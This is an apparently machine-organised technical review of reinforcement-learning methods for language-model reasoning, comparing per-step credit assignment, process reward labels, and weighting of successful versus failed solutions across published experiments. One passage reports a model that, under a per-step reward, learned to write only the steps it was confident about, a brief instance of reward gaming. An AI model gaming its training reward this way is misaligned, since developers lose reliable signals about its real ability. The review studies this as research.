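In a single correct solution, a spurious step looks harmless because the model happened to recover from it. Other continuations from the same point show how often the model fails to recover. Suppose that after step 2 of the wallet problem, the model writes the needless doubling 30% of the time and then reaches the right answer in 45% of its continuations. The other 70% of the time, it goes straight to "100 / 2 = 50" and succeeds in 95% of them. Its chance of success after step 2 is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.80, so the doubling has an advantage of −0.35 and the direct step has an advantage of +0.15.

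The advantage-weighted objective with β = 0.3 lowers the probability of the doubling from 30% to about 7.5% and raises the chance of success from 80% to 91%. RFT cannot distinguish between the two steps within an accepted solution.

Setlur and colleagues coloured the steps of several right solutions by their estimated advantage. The steps with the lowest values, including Betty's doubling, were either wrong or correct but irrelevant. These examples were selected, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not measure its accuracy. The basic form of per-step DPO does not need to examine right solutions. When the doubling leads a different sample to a wrong answer, the search for the faulty step can find it there, and the penalty lowers its probability in both right and wrong solutions.

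### When the model usually recovers

The method depends on the model failing often enough after a bad step. If the model recovered from the doubling 96% of the time, the doubling would have a slightly positive advantage and training would make it more common. Setlur and colleagues describe a downward spiral in which the model practises solutions that contain the step and recovers more reliably on its training problems, which raises the step's value further. The model may still fail to recover on new problems.

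The best-of-5 estimate can hide a bad step even when the model often fails to recover from it. In the wallet example, a single continuation succeeds 45% of the time after the doubling and 95% after the direct step. The chance that at least one of five continuations succeeds is 95% after the doubling and almost 100% after the direct step, so the gap shrinks from 50 points to about 5.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested similar labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained one scoring model on labels that marked a step correct if any of eight continuations from it reached the right answer, and another on human labels. They compared how well the two models found the first wrong step in a solution and recognised solutions with no errors. The scores below combine both abilities.

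| Problems | Labels from eight continuations | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 68.2 |
| MATH | 45.8 | 62.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 17.9 | 50.7 |

Continuations gave better labels on grade-school problems and much worse ones on olympiad problems. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness to the fact that a continuation estimates the chance of later success, not whether the current step is correct. A strong model can reach the right answer after a wrong step, and a weak model can fail after a correct one. Because the sampling is also noisy, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) recommends treating the result as a count of successes rather than as the step's exact value.

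Models that check and revise their own work make the problem worse, because a later correction can make a faulty step look correct, as *Beyond the First Error* (2025) notes. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) proposes using a language model to look for such corrections. A successful continuation that explicitly revises a step then counts as a failure for that step.

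A wrong answer key causes a different error. Setlur and colleagues print one "positive" solution in which the base-16 number 1AB3 has 16 binary digits. The correct count is 13, because three of those digits are leading zeros. The solution passed because the key was wrong too. Under that key, a step that removed the zeros would have a low advantage, and training would discourage it.

### When the starting model has memorised its data

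Setlur and colleagues studied memorisation on a small planning task. Each problem is a star-shaped graph with two arms, and the model must write the path from the centre to the end of one arm. In one example, the arms are 8–17–14–13 and 8–3–10–1, and the model receives the connections in a jumbled list. To get from 8 to 13, it should write 8, 17, 14, 13. The hard part is choosing 17 over 3, which requires tracing the path back from 13. After that, the model can look up each next number in the list.

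They trained GPT-2, a 125-million-parameter language model, on 30,000 such graphs. Models trained with SFT tended to memorise the first move for each training graph. A model that can follow an arm but has only memorised which arm to choose gets about half the answers right on new graphs. They then ran per-step DPO starting from three different points in SFT. At each training iteration, they sampled five continuations per step from the current model and paired steps that shared the same opening, as their equivalence theorem requires.

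| Start of per-step DPO | State of the SFT model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration 60 | Under-trained, with high training and test loss | Training loss and test error fell sharply |
| Iteration 200 | Stopped at its lowest validation loss | Training loss and test error fell sharply |
| Iteration 580 | Over-trained, with low training loss but high validation loss | Same test error as with further SFT |

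At iterations 60 and 200, the model still often chose the wrong arm on its training graphs, so the right first move had a clear advantage. By iteration 580 it had memorised the correct arms, so its continuations succeeded on the training graphs and the first move no longer stood out from the easy ones. The penalty had no errors left to correct on those graphs, although the model still could not solve new ones. In the mathematics runs, Setlur and colleagues sampled the RFT solutions from an SFT model trained for two epochs (passes through the data) instead of the five they used for their SFT results.

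A similar problem seems to occur in mathematics. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people examine correct answers from a model trained only on final-answer rewards. Some solutions contained "miracle steps", where the correct result suddenly appeared without a valid derivation. The researchers then asked the model for the answer without any reasoning. The correct answer was among its 64 most likely responses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those it had answered correctly through other kinds of flawed solutions.

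Mang and colleagues think memorisation probably contributes, though they describe the evidence as correlational. If the model remembers the answer, a continuation from a faulty step can jump straight to it. The faulty step then has a high Q-value for a reason that will not help on an unfamiliar problem.

### Robust optimisation as an explanation

Setlur and colleagues explain the better results on new problems partly by analogy with distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model can do well overall while doing badly on a small group of examples. Group DRO, one such robust method, gives more weight to groups with a high loss. In the star graph, the first move resembles such a group because it is one hard choice among several easy ones. Weighting steps by their advantage similarly focuses training on the choices that success depends on.

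The comparison with Group DRO is meant as an intuition, not as a proof that the two methods are equivalent. Group DRO sets its weights from the loss, while the theorem's objective sets them from the advantage. A spurious step that the model has not copied well can also have a high loss. Group DRO would then train the model to write that step more reliably, whereas the theorem's objective would reduce the step's weight because its advantage is low. The analogy therefore explains the extra attention to critical steps better than it explains the removal of spurious ones.

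A separate theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement. It assumes a simplified setting in which the policy is a table of probabilities. For D training problems, and writing J for the success rate, their proof gives roughly

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi_{\text{SFT}})\;\gtrsim\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \log Z_j\Big]-\text{overestimation}-\frac{c}{\sqrt D},\qquad Z_j=\sum_{a}\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a)\,e^{A(a)/\beta}.$$

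Here a ranges over the possible next steps at point j, and c is a constant that depends on how flexible the model is. In the wallet example, the choice between doubling and halving contributes 6.6 percentage points to the first term, and the actual gain was 11 points. If both steps had the same chance of success, the contribution would be zero.

The bound supports the claim that accurate advantages help most when some choices are much better than others. We can't use it to predict the size of the gain in practice, because c has no stated value and the other two terms could cancel the first. The proof also relies on an identity that holds when the advantages are those of the SFT model itself, but the math experiments used advantages measured with best-of-5 sampling.

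### Faulty reasoning under outcome-only rewards

Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer might reduce faulty reasoning without any step labels. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that it does so under GRPO if groups are large and sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning. Let s be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, and let a and b be the success rates of sound and flawed reasoning. With σ the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages are

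$$\text{sound: }\frac{(1-s)(a-b)}{\sigma},\qquad \text{flawed: }-\frac{s(a-b)}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose half the solutions are sound, and 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the flawed ones reach the right answer. Every right answer then gets an advantage of +0.82 and every wrong answer gets −1.22. A flawed solution that happens to succeed gets the same reward as a sound one, but flawed solutions fail so often that their average advantage is −0.61, so the failures push the model away from flawed reasoning overall. Keeping only the successes, as RFT does, would also help by cutting the flawed share of the data from a half to a quarter, but the model would still be trained to imitate the remaining flawed solutions as strongly as the sound ones.

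To test the prediction, Wen and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if at least one of k samples had both a right answer and sound reasoning, as judged by a language model. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning beat its base model at every k up to 1,024.

However, some faulty reasoning persists through training. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check solutions with right answers from three models and found flawed reasoning in 20–40% of them. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with outcome rewards, its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its right answers stayed at about 30%. This is compatible with the results of Wen and colleagues, because sound solutions can still become more common as accuracy rises. For example, if accuracy rises from 40% to 80% and the flawed share stays at 30%, sound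 solutions rise from 28% to 56% of all attempts, and flawed solutions with right answers rise from 12% to 24%.

The formula also suggests that flaws will last longest on problems the model almost never reasons soundly about, because s is then close to zero and flawed reasoning gets almost no penalty on average. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found many such problems when they trained three small models with GRPO. Of the problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time, between 17% and 30% stayed below that level even though training had sampled right answers to them. A language model rated the reasoning behind those answers as poor, and for many of the problems it stayed poor throughout training. In one case, the model got the correct volume of a solid, 32, by calculating the area of an unrelated square and dividing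 by eight. Larger groups of samples and SFT on right solutions from another model did not fix these failures, so the researchers suspect a deeper flaw in how the model represents the problems.

A model's answer can also come to depend less on its written reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured how much its answer changed when they cut the reasoning short. The answer became less dependent on the reasoning in 19 of the 40, often because the model could learn the task without reasoning. When the answer hardly depends on the written steps, the advantages of those steps do little to distinguish good steps from bad. A small amount of SFT on good reasoning beforehand made the answer depend more on the reasoning, as did an extra reward for that dependence.

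"Unlearning" may also be too strong a word. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training with verifiable rewards changes the model's final output probabilities without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic reasoning errors. A faulty step could therefore become rare in the output while the model still handles the error internally much as it did before.

### Penalising flawed successes

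Penalising flawed successes reduces them. Ding and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model to detect flaws, then gave right answers a reward of +1 if the reasoning was sound and 0 if it was flawed, and wrong answers −1. Because GRPO compares each reward with the group average, a flawed success gets a positive advantage while wrong answers outnumber sound ones, and a negative advantage once sound answers outnumber wrong ones. They chose this design because penalising flawed successes as heavily as wrong answers from the start had slowed early progress, although it gave better results later. The method added less than 20% to the training time. It had the following effects on Qwen2.5-32B's results in two mathematics competitions and a multiple-choice science test.

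| Measure | Training reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed share of right answers | Outcome only | 15.5% | 10.9% | 45.7% |
| Flawed share of right answers | With flaw penalty | 7.1% | 1.7% | 42.0% |
| Accuracy | Outcome only | 38.9% | 29.5% | 51.0% |
| Accuracy | With flaw penalty | 42.4% | 33.5% | 53.1% |

The improvement was smallest on the multiple-choice test, where a model can guess. The language model that measured the shares of flawed solutions had also labelled the detector's training data, which could favour the new method. People who checked 20 right answers per test also found fewer flawed solutions, with counts falling from 4 to 2, from 1 to 0 and from 10 to 7, but these samples are small.

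Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a score from 0 to 10 for the whole solution, based on a marking scheme for each problem. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and cases where the model ignored the conditions of a mathematical operation fell from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed solutions. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one fully sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

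Both methods check the reasoning but give the whole solution a single reward, so they reduced faulty steps without penalising those steps separately. Ding and colleagues also tried a more detailed reward, based on the proportion of steps before the first error. The model learned to write only the steps it was confident about, and its progress stalled.

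## The case for penalising whole failed solutions

Locating a faulty step takes extra sampling or a second model. Zhu and colleagues used neither, and in some runs they trained only on failed solutions. On the MATH test set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained this way scored within one percentage point of the versions trained with PPO and GRPO when given one attempt per problem, and beat both when given 256. The model had no correct solutions to imitate, so the improvement must depend on where the probability goes when training takes it away from wrong solutions.

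### Where the removed probability goes

Write z for a token's logit and π for its probability, and let s be the token that appeared in the failed solution. Zhu and colleagues analyse a loss that lowers π_s directly, the same kind of penalty that Liu and colleagues use. Differentiating the formula that turns logits into probabilities gives the update:

$$\Delta z_s\;\propto\;-\pi_s(1-\pi_s),\qquad \Delta z_v\;\propto\;+\pi_s\,\pi_v\quad\text{for every other token }v.$$

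The penalised token's logit falls, and every other token's logit rises in proportion to its own probability. In the apple problem, suppose the model has written "3 + 2 = 5, 5" and assigns next-token probabilities of 0.6 to "+", 0.3 to "−" and 0.1 to "×". It samples "+" and fails. The logit updates are −0.24 for "+", +0.18 for "−" and +0.06 for "×". After a step of size one, the probabilities are about 0.50, 0.38 and 0.11. The correct token, "−", gains the most because it was already the model's second choice.

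An entropy bonus, a common way to keep a model's output varied, redistributes probability differently. It adds the entropy H of the next-token distribution to the training objective, which changes each token's logit by −π(log π + H), where π is the token's probability. The table compares the three kinds of update on the same tokens.

| Next token | Probability | Penalty for sampling "+" | Reward for sampling "−" | Entropy bonus |
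|---|---|---|---|---|
| "+" (wrong) | 0.6 | −0.24 | −0.18 | −0.23 |
| "−" (right) | 0.3 | +0.18 | +0.21 | +0.09 |
| "×" (wrong) | 0.1 | +0.06 | −0.03 | +0.14 |

The entropy bonus helps the least likely token most, and it would lower the probability of "+" just as much if "+" were correct. In a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, it can promote implausible ones just because they are rare. The penalty, by contrast, mostly preserves the model's existing ranking of the alternatives.

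Zhu and colleagues also argue that the factor 1 − π_s protects what the model already knows. A failed solution contains plenty of sound grammar and arithmetic, but a token with a probability of 0.99 gets a push of only about −0.01, so a line like "3 + 2 = 5" is fairly safe if the model is nearly certain of it. However, a correct token with a probability of 0.5 gets the strongest push. *ResRL* (2026) makes the related objection that penalties can fall on valid tokens that right and wrong solutions share.

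Over many samples, though, most of this misplaced blame cancels out. The model also samples "×" a tenth of the time and fails. Adding the average penalty for "×" to the one for "+" gives −0.18, +0.21 and −0.03, exactly the figures in the reward column. In general, if training weights each failure by −1 and samples afresh every time, the average push on a token is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v]\;\propto\;\pi_v\,(Q_v-\bar Q),$$

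where Q_v is the chance of success after token v and Q̄ is the chance of success before it. The bracket is the advantage that Setlur and colleagues estimate for whole steps by sampling continuations. A sound opening can therefore gain probability even if some of the solutions that contain it fail, much as Wen and colleagues showed for sound reasoning under GRPO. Penalising whole solutions and penalising faulty steps thus differ mainly in how noisy the signal is. The noise can be severe, because most positions deep inside a long solution occur in only one sample.

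The noise also explains how training on successes and training on failures can affect variety differently. Suppose two openings always lead to the right answer and the model uses each half the time. Each success it trains on makes the sampled opening more likely and the other less likely, so the model can drift towards one of them by chance. Training on failures would leave these probabilities unchanged, because neither opening leads to a failure. On a problem the model never solves, there are no successes to train on, and penalties keep moving probability from one wrong solution to another. This suggests penalties should work best when the model is already fairly good at the task.

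### Failures alone on mathematics problems

Zhu and colleagues trained on the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set, sampling eight solutions per problem. One run updated the model only on wrong solutions, another only on right ones, and the PPO and GRPO runs used both. Zhu and colleagues then sampled 256 solutions per test problem. AMC23 and AIME 2025 are sets of competition problems, and all figures are percentages.

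| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 | AMC23 pass@1 | AMC23 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
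| Both, successes weighted at 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Training on failures alone raised pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points, compared with 13.4 for PPO. It left pass@256 unchanged, so the model became more reliable without solving more problems in 256 tries. Training on successes alone raised pass@1 almost as much but lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points, and the resulting model did worse than the untrained one when given four or more attempts. The competition results are less certain because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3% and 46.7% is two problems.

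The comparison with PPO and GRPO does not isolate the effect of the update's sign, because the PPO and GRPO runs also included a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. Zhu and colleagues left this penalty out of the single-sign runs because those runs did better without it.

The penalty's effect is clearer in Qwen3-4B, which has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and a faster mode without it. Zhu and colleagues trained the faster mode, knowing that the model could do better than it did in that mode. Training on failures alone raised its MATH score to 94.0%, against 93.9% for GRPO and 94.5% for the untrained model in thinking mode. Training on successes alone did not improve it, and significantly reduced pass@k on MATH and AMC23. This fits the derivation above, in which penalties can bring out a good alternative that the model already has, while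 rewards strengthen whatever it currently tends to write.

Zhu and colleagues recommend training on both successes and failures but multiplying the reward for successes by 0.1. On MATH, this method equalled PPO's pass@1 and had the best or joint-best score at every number of attempts up to 64. It also avoided the noticeable decline in performance that occurred when training on failures alone continued for hundreds of gradient steps. They conclude that the penalty's protection of existing knowledge may not last, and that training may need some successes to stay stable.

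### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

All the results so far come from Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics. The NeurIPS version of Zhu and colleagues' paper adds Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and extends the claim of consistent improvement to all three models. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report independent figures for the same Llama model in *Mirage or Method?*. They asked whether several surprising results about reinforcement learning depend on how well the model already knows the task.

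They trained and tested Llama and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B separately on mathematics and on logic puzzles. MATH500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, and SynLogic contains 35 types of puzzle. Their baseline was DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that skips problems on which every sample gets the same reward. They also tried random rewards, unrelated to whether the answer is right.

| Training | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, SynLogic |
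|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 32.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Random rewards | 57.5 | 26.8 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Failures only | 68.7 | 36.9 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Successes only | 70.3 | 35.7 | 24.8 | 13.0 |
| Both (DAPO) | 71.0 | 38.6 | 42.6 | 21.0 |

Random rewards gave Qwen more than half of the improvement on mathematics that correct rewards did. *Spurious Rewards* had earlier found that random and even incorrect rewards could help, though not for Llama on mathematics. Rewarding Qwen only for the format of its answer brought it to 55.3%, so part of any gain on this model may come from presenting answers properly. A gain by Qwen on a mathematics benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the training signal taught it to reason. The same caution applies to the results of Zhu and colleagues, although Wu and colleagues tested a relative of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and not that model itself.

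Training on failures alone still scored 11 points higher than training with random rewards. It also improved Llama, which random rewards made worse. The penalty therefore carries information about mathematics.

Training on failures alone taught the models nothing on the logic puzzles, although training on successes worked and training on both worked better. If one wrong token has a probability of 0.6, another wrong token 0.39 and the right one 0.01, penalising the first by one unit step raises the second to 0.51 but leaves the right token at 0.01. A single success containing the right token would give that token a strong, direct push. Yang and colleagues raised the same objection to penalising single steps.

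Wu and colleagues considered whether Qwen had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, Qwen completed the rest word for word 21.2% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama. But random rewards also helped both models on puzzles about newly defined mathematical operations, where neither showed signs of having seen the problems. The models could already solve many of those puzzles, so Wu and colleagues argue that initial ability matters more than leaked test data.

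### Conflicting results on other models

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the experiments that train on only correct or only failed solutions. They used three models and found that the original result did not generalise well. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on either kind of solution alone improved the training reward, but less than DAPO did. On pass@32, training on failed solutions alone only equalled DAPO.

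The other two models fared worse. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had already learned long reasoning by imitating a stronger model, and training on only successes or only failures damaged that ability. Qwen3-8B-Base had not been trained that way. When trained only on successes, it wrote shorter and shorter solutions until it guessed answers without any working. When trained only on failures, its reward fluctuated without steady progress, and it sometimes produced garbled text. Tang and colleagues explain that repeated penalties keep moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones become likely enough to appear. As the derivation shows, each update favours plausible alternatives, but this gives little protection once training has penalised those too.

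They also counted how often each model wrote short word sequences that had never appeared in its earlier samples. Failures-only training produced the most new sequences, and they interpreted this as the discovery of new reasoning paths. But garbled text also contains new sequences, so this count can't be used to distinguish new ideas from nonsense.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, got a much better result by training the same distilled 7B model on failed solutions alone. They used about 40,000 mathematics questions for training and tested the model on AIME 2024 and four sets of questions less similar to the training data.

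| Training of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | Average of four other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 59.8 |
| Successes only | 49.2 | 61.3 |
| Failures only | 54.9 | 64.7 |
| Both | 54.4 | 64.7 |

One likely reason for the disagreement is that the two groups used "failures only" to mean different things. Mu and colleagues calculated GRPO's advantages for the whole group and then dropped the successes. A failure therefore gets a weight of −2.65 if the other seven samples were right, −0.38 if only one was right, and zero if all eight were wrong. This concentrates the penalty on problems that the model can nearly solve, where probability removed from a failure can move to correct solutions the model already tends to produce. The objective used by Zhu and colleagues, as given by Tang and colleagues, weights every failure equally. *AGPO* (2026) similarly attributes slow progress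 and possible instability in failures-only training to the lack of a baseline comparing each solution with others.

Other differences could also matter. Tang and colleagues divided each batch into 16 successive updates, so the later updates used samples from a slightly older version of the model. They also removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model, whereas the GRPO objective that Mu and colleagues describe includes it. Neither paper tests which of these differences is responsible.

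In a longer run by Mu and colleagues on the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the model's average score across ten tests was 41.1% before this training, 47.5% after training on both correct and failed solutions, and 49.0% after training on failures alone. The advantage of failures alone came entirely from a broad science test and four tests with distracting material added to the prompt. On the other five tests, training on failures alone scored slightly lower than training on both.

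### Comparing the weights

If training needs both successes and failures, the next question is how much weight to give each. Zhu and colleagues recommend weighting successes at a tenth. Tang and colleagues multiplied the advantages of either successes or failures by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got the best validation results with successes at half the weight of failures. The two recommendations start from different baselines, so they are further apart on some problems than they look, and on others their order reverses.

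A way to compare them comes from Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*. They write the update for a problem as

$$\nabla J = m_S\,\bar\nabla_S - m_F\,\bar\nabla_F,$$

where the first average gradient is taken over successful solutions and the second over failed ones. The positive gradient mass m_S is the weight on each success times the solve rate p, and the negative mass m_F is the weight on each failure times 1 − p. In GRPO both come to √(p(1 − p)), so the two sides always balance. With successes at a tenth of a raw reward of ±1, the masses are 0.1p and 1 − p, and their ratio changes with the difficulty of the problem. The following table gives the negative mass divided by the positive mass.

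| Solve rate | GRPO | Successes at 0.1 (Zhu and colleagues) | Successes at half (Tang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 30 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 75% | 1 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 95% | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The method of Zhu and colleagues is close to training on failures alone on hard problems, but favours successes on problems that the model solves more than 91% of the time. Qwen2.5-Math-7B began with a pass@1 of 63% on MATH and finished near 77%. Over that range, the ratio of the weight on failures to the weight on successes falls from about 6 to 3. The two recommendations therefore roughly agree for that model, but would differ greatly on a harder set of problems.

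Tang and colleagues also tested the 0.1 weighting on all three of their models, averaging scores over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and code. It beat DAPO by 1.1 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 1.2 on Qwen3-8B-Base and 0.8 on the distilled model. Even a small weight on successes was enough to avoid the harm that training on failures alone had done to two of these models. The scores come from each method's best checkpoint, chosen by its average on the same benchmarks, so they would not show a later decline.

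### What goes wrong at each extreme

Decugis and colleagues at Meta tested the balance on code. They trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model, on 25,000 competitive programming problems and rewarded programs for correctness and proper format. They had first fine-tuned Qwen on worked reasoning. Qwen initially solved about 30% of its problems and the larger model about 50%. The researchers then measured pass@1 and pass@100 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and also tested the models on AIME mathematics problems, which they had not used in this training.

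To vary only the balance, they kept the positive mass at p(1 − p) and divided the negative mass by a constant δ:

$$m_S=p(1-p),\qquad m_F=\frac{p(1-p)}{\delta}.$$

When δ is 1, the two sides balance. A value of 2 halves the penalty. A value of 0.5 doubles it, which gives the same ratio that Tang and colleagues preferred.

Favouring successes made entropy collapse. Correct programs for the same problem tend to resemble one another, so rewarding them repeatedly concentrates the model on a narrow set of outputs. In the derivation by Decugis and colleagues, the change in entropy includes an extra term that grows with the imbalance between the two masses. As printed, the term has the wrong sign for their explanation, because it would make entropy rise when successes dominate. The measurements are therefore better evidence for the effect than the derivation is.

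Favouring failed solutions kept entropy high and raised accuracy quickly at first. Later the reward declined, pass@100 dropped and balanced training caught up. To find out why, the researchers subtracted the starting model's weights from the trained model's and found that the change in the output layer, the matrix that converts the model's internal state into a logit for every token, was close to rank one.

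A rank-one change to the output layer can do very little because it shifts all the logits in one fixed pattern, scaled by a single number computed from the internal state. It could make a whole class of tokens less likely whenever the model is writing code, but it cannot make different corrections for different mistakes. In the 7B model, a single direction accounted for 78–96% of the output layer's change when training gave failures more weight than successes, compared with 61–62% when the two were balanced. The output layer also contained about 90% of the total change to the model, compared with less than 10% under balanced training.

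Decugis and colleagues attribute this to the variety of failures. Programs can go wrong in many unrelated ways, so the parts of the penalties specific to each failure point in different directions and cancel when summed. This leaves the part common to all failures, which they describe as suppressing tokens that aren't code. Successes are more alike, so their specific parts add up. From about step 600, gradients from successive batches in failure-favouring runs pointed in almost the same direction, and the narrow change kept accumulating.

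This could also explain why failures-only training deteriorated after hundreds of steps in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, although nobody has reported the same measurement for those models. It also shows a limit of averaging. Even if the average push on each token is right at every position, the network shares its weights across positions, so with limited samples the shared part of the penalty can overwhelm the specific corrections.

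The results also weaken the link between entropy and useful variety. Zhu and colleagues attribute the strong pass@256 results of failures-only training to high entropy. In the code experiments, however, entropy did not correlate with pass@100 or with the speed of learning. Wu and colleagues likewise found that training on failures alone slowed the loss of entropy on logic puzzles while accuracy stayed poor, since a model can spread its probability over many different wrong answers.

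### When to favour failures

Because each fixed balance caused problems eventually, Decugis and colleagues propose changing it during training. Their method, FADE, uses running averages of the solve rate, p̂, and of the entropy, Ĥ, to set two numbers:

$$\alpha=\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{3(1-\hat p)}{2\hat p},\,1,\,3\right),\qquad \delta=\operatorname{clip}\big(1+\hat H-H^*,\,0.3,\,1\big).$$

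Here "clip" keeps the value between the two limits that follow it, and H* is a target entropy, set to half the initial entropy. The positive mass on a problem is then p(1 − p)^α, and the negative mass is that amount divided by δ.

The first number controls which problems count most, since p(1 − p)^α is largest at a solve rate of 1/(1 + α). When the model solves 30% of its training problems, α is 3 and the problems it solves a quarter of the time count most. When it solves 60%, α is 1 and those it solves half the time count most. Hard problems provide more information per update, but their gradients are noisy because a small sample of attempts often contains no success. Fewer problems also remain hard as the model improves.

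The second number, δ, sets how much failures count relative to successes. When entropy is above the target, δ is 1 and the two count equally. If entropy falls 0.4 below the target, δ drops to 0.6 and failures count 1.67 times as much as successes. The lower limit on δ is 0.3, so failures never count more than about 3.3 times as much.

FADE reached its best pass@1 on LiveCodeBench 20,000 steps earlier than the best fixed weighting at 7B, and 2,000 steps earlier at 32B. It also had the best results across different numbers of attempts. The method only reweights solutions that training has already sampled, so each step takes about the same compute and needing fewer steps reduces the total. Entropy collapsed without the adjustment of δ, and the model lost variety without the adjustment of α. A high target H* makes training favour failures too early. With H* at 1.3, a single direction again accounted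 for 91% of the output layer's change.

FADE thus starts with a balance of successes and failures and favours failures late in training. Most of the other proposals favour failures early instead. Zhu and colleagues suggest a failures-only phase as preparation for ordinary reinforcement learning. Mu and colleagues tried something close to this on their 1.5B model, using only failures for the first two of three training stages and both successes and failures for the last. The model averaged 49.6% over the ten tests, compared with 49.0% when trained on only failures throughout and 47.5% when trained on both throughout.

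Tang and colleagues also apply their extra penalty early, but only to some tokens. They found that penalising likely tokens raised entropy, while penalising unlikely ones lowered it. This follows from the update formula. In the apple example, penalising "×", which has a probability of 0.1, gives +0.06 to "+", +0.03 to "−" and −0.09 to "×", so most of the removed probability goes to the token that was already most likely. Their method, A3PO, therefore doubles the weight of the most likely fifth of tokens in failed solutions and the least likely fifth in successful ones, then gradually returns both weights to normal over the first 200 steps.

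On Qwen3-8B-Base, A3PO averaged 53.2% over three mathematics tests, compared with 48.3% for DAPO. Removing either the extra penalty on failures or the extra reward for successes reduced A3PO's average to 50.8%. Keeping the extra weights throughout training gave 51.8%. Tang and colleagues attribute this last result to a mismatch between the two programs that reinforcement learning usually uses, one to sample solutions and the other to train the model. The two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and heavier penalties on failures widened that gap, which can destabilise training.

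The evidence for starting with failures therefore comes from mathematics, where the models already had strong abilities to bring out, while the evidence for waiting comes from code and much longer runs. Tang and colleagues trained for 300 steps and Decugis and colleagues for tens of thousands, although the steps may differ in size. Emphasising failures early could help in a short run but still lead to a rank-one change if it continued. When Decugis and colleagues replaced FADE's measurements with a schedule based only on the number of steps, pass@10 and pass@100 fell, so the best time to change the balance probably depends more on the model's entropy and solve rate than on how long it has trained.

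## The case that successes are nearly enough

The right weight on failures is so hard to find that a developer might set it to zero. In Setlur and colleagues' experiments, RFT matched SFT trained on twice as many problems, without penalising wrong solutions. Xiong and colleagues argue that training on successes alone performs almost as well as full reinforcement learning, as long as the successes keep being sampled from the model as it improves.

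### RAFT and RAFT++

The starting point is RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), which repeats RFT throughout training. At each iteration, the current model writes four solutions to each of 1,024 problems, drawn from a collection of about 860,000 that ranges from school exercises to olympiad problems.

One iteration involves several updates, so the model soon differs from the version that wrote the samples. RAFT++ corrects for this with two devices from PPO. For each token of a right solution, it computes the ratio s between the token's current probability and its probability at sampling, and maximises

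$$\min\big(s,\ \operatorname{clip}(s,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\big).$$

With ε = 0.2, training stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by a fifth. Without this clipping, using the ratio did worse than plain RAFT. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Training | Penalises failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
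| None | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE, rewards of ±1 | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |
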